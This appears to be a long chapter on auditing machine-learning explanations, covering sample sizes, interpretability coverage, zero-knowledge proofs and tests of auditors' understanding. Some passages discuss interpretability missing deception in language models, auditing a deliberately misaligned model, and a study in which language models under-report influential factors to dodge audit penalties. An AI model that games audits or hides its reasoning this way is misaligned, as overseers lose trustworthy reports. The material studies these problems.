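An auditor needs 299 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a pattern present in 1% of cases, which is why the postcode test used about 300 pairs. For a pattern present in 0.1% of cases, the auditor needs 2,995. Seeing at least five examples is closer to what someone would want before describing a pattern in a report, and for the 1% pattern, a 95% chance of that takes a little over 900 cases.

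The arithmetic also assumes that the explanation reveals the pattern whenever it is present. Low fidelity therefore increases the sample an auditor needs. If half of the explanations leave out the relevant factor, the number of cases needed to find one example of the 1% pattern rises from 299 to 598, and if all of them leave it out, no sample is large enough.

Random sampling is inefficient when the auditor knows roughly where to look. In the invented population above, 80 of the 10,000 applicants have Dev's combination of a short history, high utilisation, a delinquency and few inquiries.

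| Sampling method | Share of sampled cases like Dev's | Cases needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from all applicants | 0.8% | 373 |
| Stratified by decision | 14.3% of refusals | 20 refusals, plus a sample of approvals |
| Targeted at his combination of factors | 100% | 1 |

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the cases into groups and draws a set number from each. This avoids having very few cases from a small group, as can happen with a random sample, but the auditor has to choose the groups in advance and weight the results afterwards. Without weighting, a sample of 20 refusals and 20 approvals would overrepresent refusals, since only 5.6% of the applicants were refused.

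Targeted sampling is the way to confirm a suspicion that takes by far the least work. Complaints, decisions near the threshold and odd local explanations are all sensible places to start. But it doesn't show how common a problem is, and finding nothing is only weak evidence that there is no problem, because the auditor may have had the wrong suspicion. A claim such as "fewer than 1% of decisions show this pattern" needs a random sample, either of all cases or within each group. I would therefore be wary of an audit that reports only striking examples, or only a random sample too small to include the groups at risk.

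### Withholding poor explanations

Anyone can raise the average quality of a set of explanations by discarding the bad ones, but this leaves some cases without an explanation. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have an explanation, and 100 of the explanations are poor. If a filter removes 200 explanations, including 70 of the poor ones, the share of poor explanations falls from 10% to just under 4%, but one applicant in five no longer has an explanation.

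In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues trained a filter of this kind, called REX. It estimates an explanation's quality from its attributions and its measured faithfulness and stability. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the case to a person. They tested REX on five datasets, setting it to withhold between 1% and 25% of cases. At every rate, it caught more poor explanations on average than four simpler filters.

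They also measured how often each filter rated a good explanation above a poor one, where guessing would score 0.5. REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99. A filter based on the model's confidence in its predictions scored only 0.24 on a dataset about sleep, so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. A company that explains only its confident predictions can't assume it has kept the good explanations. In a harder test, people rated 1,050 explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will be a goal. REX still made many mistakes, scoring 0.64, while the next best filter scored 0.53.

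On the five datasets, the filter counted an explanation as good if it was faithful, stable and plausible. For three of them, plausibility depended partly on whether the explanation gave little weight to features that ought to be irrelevant, some for reasons of fairness. A true explanation that exposed a model's reliance on a protected attribute could therefore count as poor, and the filter would learn to withhold it. Withholding such explanations makes sense when a person takes over the decision, but in an audit it would remove the most important evidence. An auditor should ask what the filter counts as poor and how many explanations it withheld in each group.

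Some methods can improve explanation quality without leaving cases unexplained. *Selective Explanations* (2024) proposes detecting the inaccurate results of a fast explanation method and improving a chosen fraction of them. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the model's uncertainty about poorly defined parts of its decision boundary to predict which explanations will be unreliable. The system can then send those cases to a method that needs more computation or defer them. The first option takes more computing time but preserves coverage, which is usually the better trade-off for an auditor.

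### How often the insides of a language model can be explained

Availability is a much bigger problem for methods that explain a language model's internal workings. The tracing method behind the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 replaces parts of the model with more interpretable ones, then graphs the steps from prompt to response. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, which they call "a biased sample", and even those captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

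Coverage this low is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method to rule something out. Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and developed the method, say there is a very significant likelihood that it would miss an important safety-relevant computation. If auditors find no sign of deception in the prompts that the method can explain, that is little evidence about the other three quarters, especially as deception might be harder to trace than arithmetic.

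The figure dates from March 2025. The early graphs took as given the model's attention patterns, which govern how it moves information between positions in the text. That July, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added a way to explain attention, which they described as a major missing piece. A newer method from Anthropic does not use graphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a snapshot of another model's internal activity in plain text, and a second to rebuild the activity from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding.

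| Method | What the developers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs, 2025 | Prompts that gave satisfying insight | About 25% |
| Natural language autoencoders, 2026 | Variation in internal activity recovered from the text | 60–80% |
| Natural language autoencoders, 2026 | Attempts to steer a rhyme by editing the text that worked | About 50% |
| Natural language autoencoders, 2026 | Trials in which an AI auditor succeeded, without the training data | 12–15%, against under 3% without the method |

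(The last row comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), about a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.)

These figures don't show progress from 25% to 80%. The newer method produces a description for every snapshot, so its nominal availability is 100%, but some descriptions may not be usable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims in the descriptions about the text the model was reading. They advise readers to trust broad themes, and claims that recur across neighbouring words, more than specific details.

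The recovered share of the activity doesn't measure how many explanations are usable either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small Qwen model in which the describing model first learned from entirely implausible statements. After the usual training, the pair rebuilt the activity almost as accurately as ordinary versions did, although 99.3% of the statements were implausible. The auditing trials are the best guide to practical value. A success rate of 12% to 15% is a real improvement over 3%, but an auditor who found nothing with the method would have little reason to clear the model.

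Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the features found by sparse autoencoders, an older tool, can also have "unpredictable coverage gaps". If an auditor searches for an active deception feature and finds none, the autoencoder may have no feature for deception.

### One global explanation or many local ones

A global explanation seems to avoid these problems because it applies to every case. For the lending model, the sentence "the lender denies anyone who incurs at least two of the three penalties" gives the decision for all sixteen profiles. With local rules that are always right, covering the same profiles takes eight rules, three for denials and five for approvals, and someone who read all eight might still miss the simple principle behind them.

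Where no such principle exists, the usual substitute is a simple model trained to imitate the complex one. Ribeiro and colleagues object that people can't tell where the imitation is accurate. Suppose someone summarises the lending model as "deny if delinquency and many inquiries, otherwise approve". This summary makes a prediction for every applicant, and in the invented population it agrees with the lender on 95.4% of them. But it predicts approval for 460 of the 560 people the lender refused, and all 460 have short histories and high utilisation. A global explanation makes wrong predictions for cases that a narrower one would leave uncovered, and these errors are harder to notice when most applicants get the loan.

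There may be no single account of how a language model performs a task. Researchers have mostly looked for one by averaging over many prompts, which assumes that the model uses the same mechanism each time. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, challenge that assumption and look for the mechanism behind each prompt separately. If mechanisms differ between prompts, an average could fail to describe any of them well, and an auditor would again have to rely on a sample of cases.

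A global explanation, where available, is still the better starting point for an audit because it makes predictions that individual cases can refute. The lending summary predicts approval for 9,900 of the 10,000 applicants. An auditor who drew 63 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one the lender had refused, and a local explanation of that refusal would show what the summary had left out.

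## What an auditor can verify when the audited company supplies the explanations

A lender that explains its own loan refusals controls both the model and the explanation software, and it wants to pass the audit. A company in this position can give misleading explanations, so an auditor has to work out which of its claims an outsider can check.

### Comparing explanations with decisions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give the outside auditor very little to work with: a random sample of real cases, the model's decision on each, and the company's explanation of each decision. A group of applicants who pooled their letters would have the same material. An explanation is again a region around the case with a simple rule for it. Three quantities matter:

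- *local error*: the share of real cases inside the region on which the rule and the model disagree
- *failure rate*: the share of cases whose explanation has a local error of at least γ, a tolerance the auditor chooses
- *local mass*: the share of all real cases that fall inside the region

The auditor wants to estimate the failure rate rather than the average local error. The average would be simpler to use, but it can be the same whether a few people get terrible explanations or everybody gets mediocre ones.

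For a rule like "deny if delinquency", local mass is the rule's coverage, and local error is the amount by which its precision falls short of 100%. In the invented population used earlier to measure coverage, the lender could explain Ana's refusal with any of these rules:

| Deny if the applicant has | Local mass | Local error | Applicants needed to expect 100 in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delinquency | 5% | 64% | 2,000 |
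| A delinquency and many inquiries | 1% | 0% | 10,000 |
| All four adverse factors | 0.2% | 0% | 50,000 |

An auditor would quickly find that the first rule is badly wrong. Among 400 random applicants, about 20 have a delinquency, and the lender approves about 13 of those. The other two rules are correct, but confirming the narrower one takes five times as many applicants.

### Why narrow explanations take so many cases

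Let λ be the smallest local mass of any of the company's explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove one result about how many cases are too few and another about how many are enough:

too few: n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

enough: n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²), ignoring constants and logarithms

ε₂ is the error the auditor accepts in the failure rate, and ε₁ is the fraction by which the tolerance γ may vary. If γ is 10% and ε₁ is 0.5, local errors between 5% and 15% may or may not count as failures. ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, while c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. If the sample is too small, any auditing method will get the failure rate wrong at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. When ε is small, both figures grow roughly as 1/λ. With the values above, the second term of the upper figure is 40,000 cases if λ is 1% and 400,000 if it is 0.1%.

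The method behind the second result splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations for the other. Each test needs several cases from the same region. If that region holds a share λ of all cases, the auditor must sample about m/λ cases to find m from the region.

No cleverer method could do much better, even one that combined single observations from thousands of regions. Suppose that in one company every rule is wrong for half of its region, while in another half of the rules are always right and the other half are always wrong. An auditor with one observation per region would find 50% disagreement in both companies, even though every explanation fails in the first and only half fail in the second. Two observations per region would begin to distinguish them. The proof constructs harder versions of this problem, in which fewer than about 1/ε observations from a region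 give the auditor no information about which kind of model the company has.

Local mass can be extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. An explanation that uses a ball-shaped region and a linear rule can't follow the curve unless the ball is tiny. For any case on the outer sphere, such an explanation has either a local error of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum mass is less than one in a billion, so an auditor would need more than a billion cases to expect even one other case in the region.

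The example is artificial. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that practical methods have the same problem, but they don't measure it. Their argument is strongest for images, because a heatmap describes the pixels of one photograph, and the linear rule it implies would probably fail on almost any other. The lower bound also describes the worst case, so a particular company may be easier to audit.

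Rules on tabular data with few features often have enough local mass for an auditor to check, as the lending table illustrates. The theory doesn't apply to Shapley values, and passing its test is only a minimum requirement. For example, the rule "deny if delinquency and many inquiries" has no local error but omits the lender's largest penalty.

### What more access adds

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders who see only individual decisions and explanations can't guarantee that a complex model's explanations are true. They call for an auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or the training data, but don't specify which kind is needed.

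| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations for a random sample | Rules that apply to many people | Narrow explanations |
| Answers to cases the auditor submits | Any stated region, however rare | Whether real applicants get the same answers |
| The model itself | Every possible case in a region, if the computation is feasible | How common those cases are, and whether the company really uses this model |

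The second level removes the main bottleneck, because the auditor no longer has to wait for real cases to fall in the region. *XAudit* (Yadav et al.) describes how to check a rule's precision by sampling cases that meet its conditions. The number of cases needed depends only on the accuracy and confidence the auditor wants, so it is the same whether the rule applies to one person in ten or one in a billion. But the auditor has to know what realistic cases in that region look like.

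*XAudit* is mainly about how much explanations help if the company is honest. Unlike counterfactuals for linear models, rules may not help at all. A rule can be true but cover only cases whose decisions the auditor could already have inferred, so in the worst case the auditor needs about as many queries as without explanations. But in an experiment on income data, typical rules cut the number of queries by more than half.

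For decision trees, the explanation is the path the case took through the tree. If the feature under investigation is on the path, the audit is over. If not, the auditor changes another feature on the path to reach a different branch and asks again. In the worst case, this takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were much lower:

| Data | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
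|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 188–1,158 | 9–11 | 160–299 |
| Forest cover | 119–4,196 | 2 | 9–17 |
| Credit card default | 234–1,030 | 17–54 | 176–905 |

These savings depend on honest explanations, and checking for honesty can take more testing than the explanations save. Random testing needs about 300 pairs to find a postcode effect present in 1% of them, whereas checking a rule's precision to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 cases. Yadav and colleagues conclude that if the company is likely to lie, the auditor should ignore the rules and test the model directly. This is a serious objection to using company-supplied explanations as evidence, at least when the audit question is as simple as whether one feature matters.

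Counterfactuals are easy to check in a small model. If the lender tells Ana that she would have been approved with no delinquency and few inquiries, the auditor can submit that profile and confirm the approval. Four more queries, each correcting one factor, confirm that no single change would have been enough. But with 20 yes-or-no facts and a counterfactual that changes five of them, the auditor would have to rule out 6,195 smaller combinations of changes. Testing a sample of them can refute the company's claim that no smaller change would be enough, but can't prove it.

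If the company answers every query with a different model from the one it uses on applicants, the auditor can't detect this from the answers alone. As a remedy, Yadav and colleagues suggest that the company hand its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

An auditor who has the model can also examine whole regions at once. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) does this to find people who would be rejected no matter what they did to improve their application. The auditor needs the classifier and a description of the region, such as a range for each feature, but no data on individuals. An auditor who checks only the people in a dataset may report that everyone in the region can change their outcome when someone there can't, an error the paper calls a blindspot.

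An auditor with access to the model still faces two difficulties, the first of which is computation. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) studies how hard it is to find a set of features that is enough to determine a model's output. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, this is harder for individual cases than for the whole model if the model is a neural network or decision tree, but easier for individual cases if the model is linear.

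Local error also depends on which cases are common, and an auditor can't learn that from the model's parameters. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim et al., 2026) studies how to estimate the average decision in the region around each case, a problem that includes checking rules. It proves that in some settings no finite sample is enough, even if the auditor knows the model completely. Whether sampling can work depends on how many cases one can pick so that none lies in another's region. If a lender uses eight fixed rules that don't overlap, that number is at most eight, and the audit is manageable even if one of the rules applies to hardly anyone. If the auditor can accept errors about very rare cases, the smallest local mass can therefore make an audit look harder than it is.

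### Proof that the company ran the promised calculation

Companies often refuse to hand over their models. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to verify an explanation while keeping the model secret, using two cryptographic tools. A commitment is like a sealed envelope whose contents the company can't change later and nobody else can read. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs.

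The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each applicant, it then supplies the decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. The applicant or an auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. The company and the applicant each contribute a random number, so neither can control which random variants of the case LIME uses. This prevents the company from rerunning LIME until it produces a harmless reason.

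Producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes for standard LIME on a neural network, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A variant that first searches for the nearest decision boundary took nearly five minutes. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the data had at most 23 features. These times may be acceptable for a small credit model but are not evidence that the method would work for a large language model.

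The proof shows that the company followed the agreed procedure with the committed model, but not that LIME describes the model well. Yadav and colleagues also say that it offers no protection if the company corrupted the model before committing to it, and that protecting against this would require a further proof about how the company trained the model.

An auditor may be able to conclude very little from even a perfectly computed explanation. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation uninformative if, on any random sample of cases, the models that fit both a decision and its explanation can produce every pattern of outputs that the models that fit the decision can. By this test, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general. SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth,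 as are rules with less than perfect precision. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, as long as the number is finite and the rules don't overlap.

This standard is demanding because it counts only what the auditor can exclude with certainty. With a verified precision of 95%, an auditor still knows what to expect for most random applicants who meet the rule, but not which of them are the exceptions. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work. Their positive results are more useful in practice. They show that the same explanations become informative if the auditor knows that the model is simple, for example that its trees have limited depth. A rule with perfect precision is informative about any tree, and so is a counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest, because each fixes the decision throughout a region.

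An auditor should therefore ask for a verified fact about the model along with the explanation. Yadav and colleagues mention one candidate, a distance within which altering any applicant's data never changes the model's decision. The company could prove such a distance once, in zero knowledge, and attach it to every explanation.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) shows how to verify the quality of explanations that predict how a model's output would change with different training data. The untrusted party does the computationally intensive work, and the verifier checks the result by retraining the model a number of times that depends on the required accuracy but not on the size of the dataset. The auditor must be able to retrain the model, which most outside auditors can't do.

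### Hiding the auditor's questions

An auditor who submits questions openly shows the company which answers matter. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

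Fairness audits are vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose an auditor compares approval rates in two groups of 200 people, and the difference is one percentage point above the limit. The company has to change only two answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that conceals which answers count:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers.
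3. The auditor reads the answers for a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the company from learning which entries the auditor read.
4. The auditor compares the groups and also checks some "canaries", which are cases whose real answers the auditor already knows, for example from the company's public service.

The retrieval step takes about a millisecond for a database large enough to hold a million yes-or-no decisions. Godinot and colleagues calculated how often the canaries would expose a company that hid half of its disparity between groups. With 50 canaries, hiding the questions raised the detection rate from 68% to 90% for race in a dataset on criminal reoffending. For language in a dataset of social media posts, the rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the disparity was tiny and the smaller group made up 8% of the cases.

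Hiding the questions roughly doubled the detection rate in most settings, but this result depends on the company being cautious. In the ordinary audit, the company removes half of the disparity, which is just enough to pass. When the questions are hidden, it removes the whole disparity because it doesn't know which cases the auditor will read. For race, that means changing 156 of 2,778 answers (5.6%) instead of 39 of 1,389 (2.8%). A company willing to accept roughly even odds of failing could change only 2.8% of the larger set, and the canaries would then detect it no more often than in the ordinary audit. Hiding the questions still helps, because the company can no longer be sure of passing.

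The company also knows all the candidates, so it can still adjust its answers across the whole set. Running the model on encrypted questions would avoid this but take much more computation. Secure hardware is another option if the auditor trusts its manufacturer. The protocol audits decisions, and Godinot and colleagues didn't test it on explanations. In principle, a company could commit to an explanation for every candidate case in the same way, and the auditor could then compare the explanations in the hidden sample with the model's decisions.

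The choice of questions matters even if the company can't see them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking only the factors an explanation calls important, as an auditor with a limited budget may want to do, rewards under-reporting. In the paper's set-up, a language model reports how much each part of the input influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces some of those parts several times and applies a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported influence and the share of replacements that changed the answer.

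Suppose a factor changes the answer half of the time and the auditor tries three replacements. Three trials can't split evenly, so a truthful report of 0.5 still incurs an average penalty of about 0.08. If the company reports 0 instead, the auditor never checks the factor and there is no penalty. The remedy is to reserve some checks for factors chosen independently of the report. Zhang and colleagues prove that this makes truthful reporting better than reporting nothing, but not that it is the best possible strategy. When they told five language models the payoffs, the models almost always switched between honesty and suppression as the audit rule changed.

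A company that faces penalties for inaccurate explanations has a similar incentive to name as few factors as possible. For example, its notice to Ana might list only the delinquency and the inquiries.

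## Actual understanding: what the auditor can show they know

An auditor can misunderstand a system even when the explanation they are given is true. Suppose Ana's notice lists only the delinquency and the inquiries, and the auditor confirms that the lender refuses everyone who has both. If the auditor assumes that the lender approves everyone else, they will miss refusals like Cara's and Dev's. To catch mistakes like this, someone has to test the auditor's understanding as well as the explanation.

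Stumpf and colleagues define actual understanding as how accurately a person understands a model and its inputs, outputs and explanations. Researchers measure it with questions that have right answers. Perceived understanding is how well people believe they understand the same things, and researchers measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave".

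### Understanding an explanation, a decision or a model

In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith asked researchers to say whether they are measuring understanding of an explanation, of an output or of a model. In Ana's case, someone who understands the explanation, which is her notice, knows that it cites a delinquency and many inquiries. Someone who understands the output, which is the lender's decision, also knows that these two were enough for a refusal, and that her history and utilisation added another 4 points. Someone who understands the model knows which other applicants the lender would refuse.

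*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) tested the first kind, using explanations of recommendations. After each explanation disappeared from the screen, participants answered two questions about it. One was about a factual detail, and the other required them to combine at least two pieces of information to work out a practical consequence or a condition. This is a reasonable way to find out whether people took in what they read, but an auditor could answer every question correctly after reading a false or misleading explanation.

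*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that understanding why a model made one prediction may differ in kind from understanding the whole model, and may involve different mental abilities. Philosophers disagree about whether only true explanations can produce understanding. An auditor can leave that debate open as long as answers are judged against the model's behaviour rather than against the explanation.

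### What counts as understanding a model

Stumpf and colleagues draw on Kulesza and colleagues' distinction between shallow and deep mental models. A driver can operate a car with a shallow model of it, but a mechanic needs a deep one to repair it.

The same distinction applies to the lending model, where shallow understanding is enough to audit the current decisions but not to judge a planned change. An auditor who knows that the lender refuses anyone with at least two of the three penalties can predict all sixteen decisions. But if the lender raised its threshold from 0 to 1, it would approve three of the six profiles it now refuses, because they score 0.5. An auditor who didn't know the size of the penalties couldn't predict that.

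Sanneman and Shah divide understanding into three levels, which they adapted from research on what people such as pilots need to know about their surroundings. The first is knowing what the system did, the second is knowing why, and the third is knowing what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. In Ana's case, an auditor who reached all three levels would know that the lender refused her, that it did so because she incurred at least two penalties, and that it would still refuse her if she corrected any one factor.

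*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) defines understanding by what a person can do. It reviews ideas from philosophy, psychology, education and computer science and groups the relevant abilities into six clusters. The questions in the last column apply these clusters to the lending model.

| Ability | Meaning | Example of a test question |
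|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing what a piece of information refers to | Does a higher score help or hurt the applicant? |
| Assessing | Judging whether an output or other aspect is adequate | Is high utilisation a true reason for refusing someone with a long history? |
| Predicting | Anticipating the system's behaviour | Will the lender refuse Dev? |
| Intervening | Changing the input or the system to achieve a goal | Which single corrections would get Cara a loan? |
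| Explaining | Giving causes, or describing how the parts work together | Why would lower utilisation reduce Ana's score but not Ben's? |
| Designing | Specifying the parts and how they fit together | Write a formula that produces all sixteen decisions. |

The abilities near the bottom of the table tend to be more demanding, but they don't always include the ones above. Someone might explain how a hiring system works without knowing enough about the job to judge its rankings. Speith and colleagues don't think everyone needs the most demanding abilities. In their hiring example, April, a rejected applicant, needs to assess what led to her own rejection. Sam, an external auditor, has to assess the fairness of the system's results as a whole and reliably predict that they will stay fair.

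This account is the most useful of the three for designing a test, because questions can be written for each ability. It can also be very easy to satisfy. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adapts it so that people count as understanding something if they have "one or several" of the relevant abilities. By that standard, an auditor who knows only that a high score is bad understands the lending model. An audit plan should therefore name the abilities the auditor needs before anyone writes the questions.

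### Four kinds of test

In the most common test, people predict a model's output for a new case. Researchers also use this test to grade the explanations that language models write, but here it is used to grade the person making the prediction.

In a second test, the person sees a case and the model's decision, then predicts the decision for an altered version of the case or chooses the alteration that would reverse it. This is closer to many audit questions, such as whether an applicant's postcode affects the outcome.

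Another option is to ask which factor caused an error. Suppose a clerk wrongly records Cara's utilisation as high and the lender refuses her. An auditor who knows about the joint penalty would check the entries for history and utilisation. One who knows only the rule about delinquency and inquiries would have expected an approval, and might waste time looking for a delinquency that isn't in the file. (Researchers can also plant a fault in the model itself and see whether auditors find it.)

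In the last kind of test, the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), researchers pause a simulated task at random moments and ask participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Stumpf and colleagues suggest using it to check whether explanations give people the information they need. It suits jobs where people must track a changing situation. Most auditors can stop and look things up, so a test that lets them use their notes would usually be fairer.

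### Baselines, questions and scores

Suppose an auditor knows only that the lender refuses people with both a delinquency and many inquiries, and predicts approval for everyone else. The auditor gets 14 of the 16 profiles right. Someone who knows nothing and always answers "approve" gets 10, so 14 is a weaker result than it looks. The table compares the two on other sets of questions. The third and fourth rows use the invented population of 10,000 applicants, of whom the lender refuses 560.

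| Questions | Always "approve" | Knows only the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 profiles | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Only the 4 profiles the rule covers | 0% | 100% |
| Random applicants | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Equal numbers of refused and approved applicants | 50% | 59% |
| All 32 pairs of profiles that differ in one factor: does the decision change? | 62.5% | 75% |

The auditor's knowledge is the same in every row, but the score ranges from 59% to 100%. On random applicants, using the rule scores only one percentage point higher than always giving the same answer, because the lender approves nearly everyone. If the questions come only from profiles the rule covers, the auditor gets a perfect score and the test doesn't reveal what the rule leaves out.

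The questions about changes reveal more. Of the 32 changes, 12 reverse the decision, and the auditor identifies only 6 of those 12. The auditor misses all four reversals caused by changing history or utilisation, and so would wrongly report that neither factor matters.

A fixed answer is one possible baseline, but to measure what an explanation taught someone, researchers also need to know how well that person would have done without it. This can be hard to find out. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a study in which participants had to work out a model's behaviour from the explanations in front of them, so the researchers couldn't put the same questions to a control group that had no explanations. Questions that describe only the case and ask for the model's decision avoid this problem, because people can attempt them with or without an explanation.

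The best-designed baseline comes from Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their prediction test has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 cases with the correct answers and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They study the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They make the predictions from step 2 again.

The improvement between the two rounds measures the effect of the explanations, but it could also include some benefit from studying the same cases twice, because no group repeated the exercise without explanations.

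The cases in the test are different from the ones with explanations, because an explanation can reveal the model's answer, as when LIME reports a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the correct answer and assuming the model agreed. They required an answer to every question, because a narrow rule looks better than it is if people can skip the questions it doesn't cover.

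Auditors should add cases on which plausible accounts of the model disagree. Cara and Dev are the two profiles that distinguish "delinquency and many inquiries" from the full rule. A random sample of applicants might contain very few people like them. Short tests are also imprecise, since an auditor who gets 14 of 16 random questions right could have a true success rate between about 62% and 98%.

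Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing performance on individual questions rather than adding up a total score. When an auditor scores 14 out of 16 and both wrong answers concern applicants with a short history and high utilisation, those answers show what the auditor has misunderstood, which the total does not.

### What the experiments found

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. The students predicted how one model would classify movie reviews and whether another would predict that a person earned more than $50,000. They saw one of five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchors.

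Before they saw any explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME improved accuracy on incomes by 11.3 percentage points (±8.8). An explanation that compared each case with a typical example improved predictions about altered cases by 9.5 points (±8.6). No other result was clearly different from zero, including the 0.3-point improvement on incomes from combining four kinds of explanation.

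Even the two successes are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, 10 grouped by type of data and 10 by type of test, and on average one in twenty would pass their threshold by chance. The margins of error are also wide enough that the other methods could have produced useful improvements. The experiment is good evidence that explanations don't reliably produce large gains, but it can't show that any particular method is useless.

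One example from the study shows how a true explanation can fail to help. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the Anchors rule gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. Students then had to predict the result for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so it gave no information about the altered review. Students who saw any of the explanations got only 7 of 13 answers right.

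Students also had to rely on memory, because they couldn't look back at the explained cases while making predictions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) addresses this problem by alternating between studying and testing. It also describes an earlier study in which heatmaps didn't help people predict how a model would answer questions about images.

A simple model can be much easier to understand than an explained one. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model that estimated the prices of New York apartments. Some saw a formula with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Others saw a formula with eight features or only the estimates. The apartments and the rounded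 estimates were the same for almost every question, so any differences came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's estimates best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even though they had a complete and true account of the model. Both results held in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. An auditor therefore can't assume that full disclosure produces understanding.

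The same experiments showed that predicting a model's output is different from judging whether it is right. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. Participants who could see either formula corrected this overestimate less than participants who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual layout. The difference disappeared in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, when a message pointed out the layout. There was also no difference in the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Auditors could likewise decide what outcome would be reasonable before they look at how the model reached its own.

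Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that prediction tests can be misleading about which explanations are useful. They simulated an AI that judged whether a plate of food was high in fat and explained its answers with either photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When 183 people predicted the AI's answers, they were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In a second experiment, 102 people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers and explanations. When the AI was wrong, those 65 gave the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with ingredients.

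The prediction test was weak, however. The true fat content was on the screen, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Anyone who ignored the explanations and always assumed the AI was right would have scored about 75%, well above the actual average. People could also see the explanation of each case while making their prediction, so the test partly measured how well they read it. A better test might have found the difference between photographs and ingredients.

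Buçinca and colleagues also point out that prediction tests force people to study the AI, whereas people making ordinary decisions can ignore it. Liao and colleagues object that these tests miss what users need explained in real tasks. Both criticisms matter less for auditors, whose job is to study the system. But auditors also have to notice bad outputs, and the second experiment shows that a test of prediction alone would miss that ability.

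More recent evidence comes from Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* In this experiment, 271 people studied a system that recommends restaurants to groups of five. The system added up everyone's ratings, counted the ratings above 3, or chose the restaurant whose lowest rating was highest. Participants saw no explanation, a sentence of text, or the text with a chart. They then answered two questions of each type:

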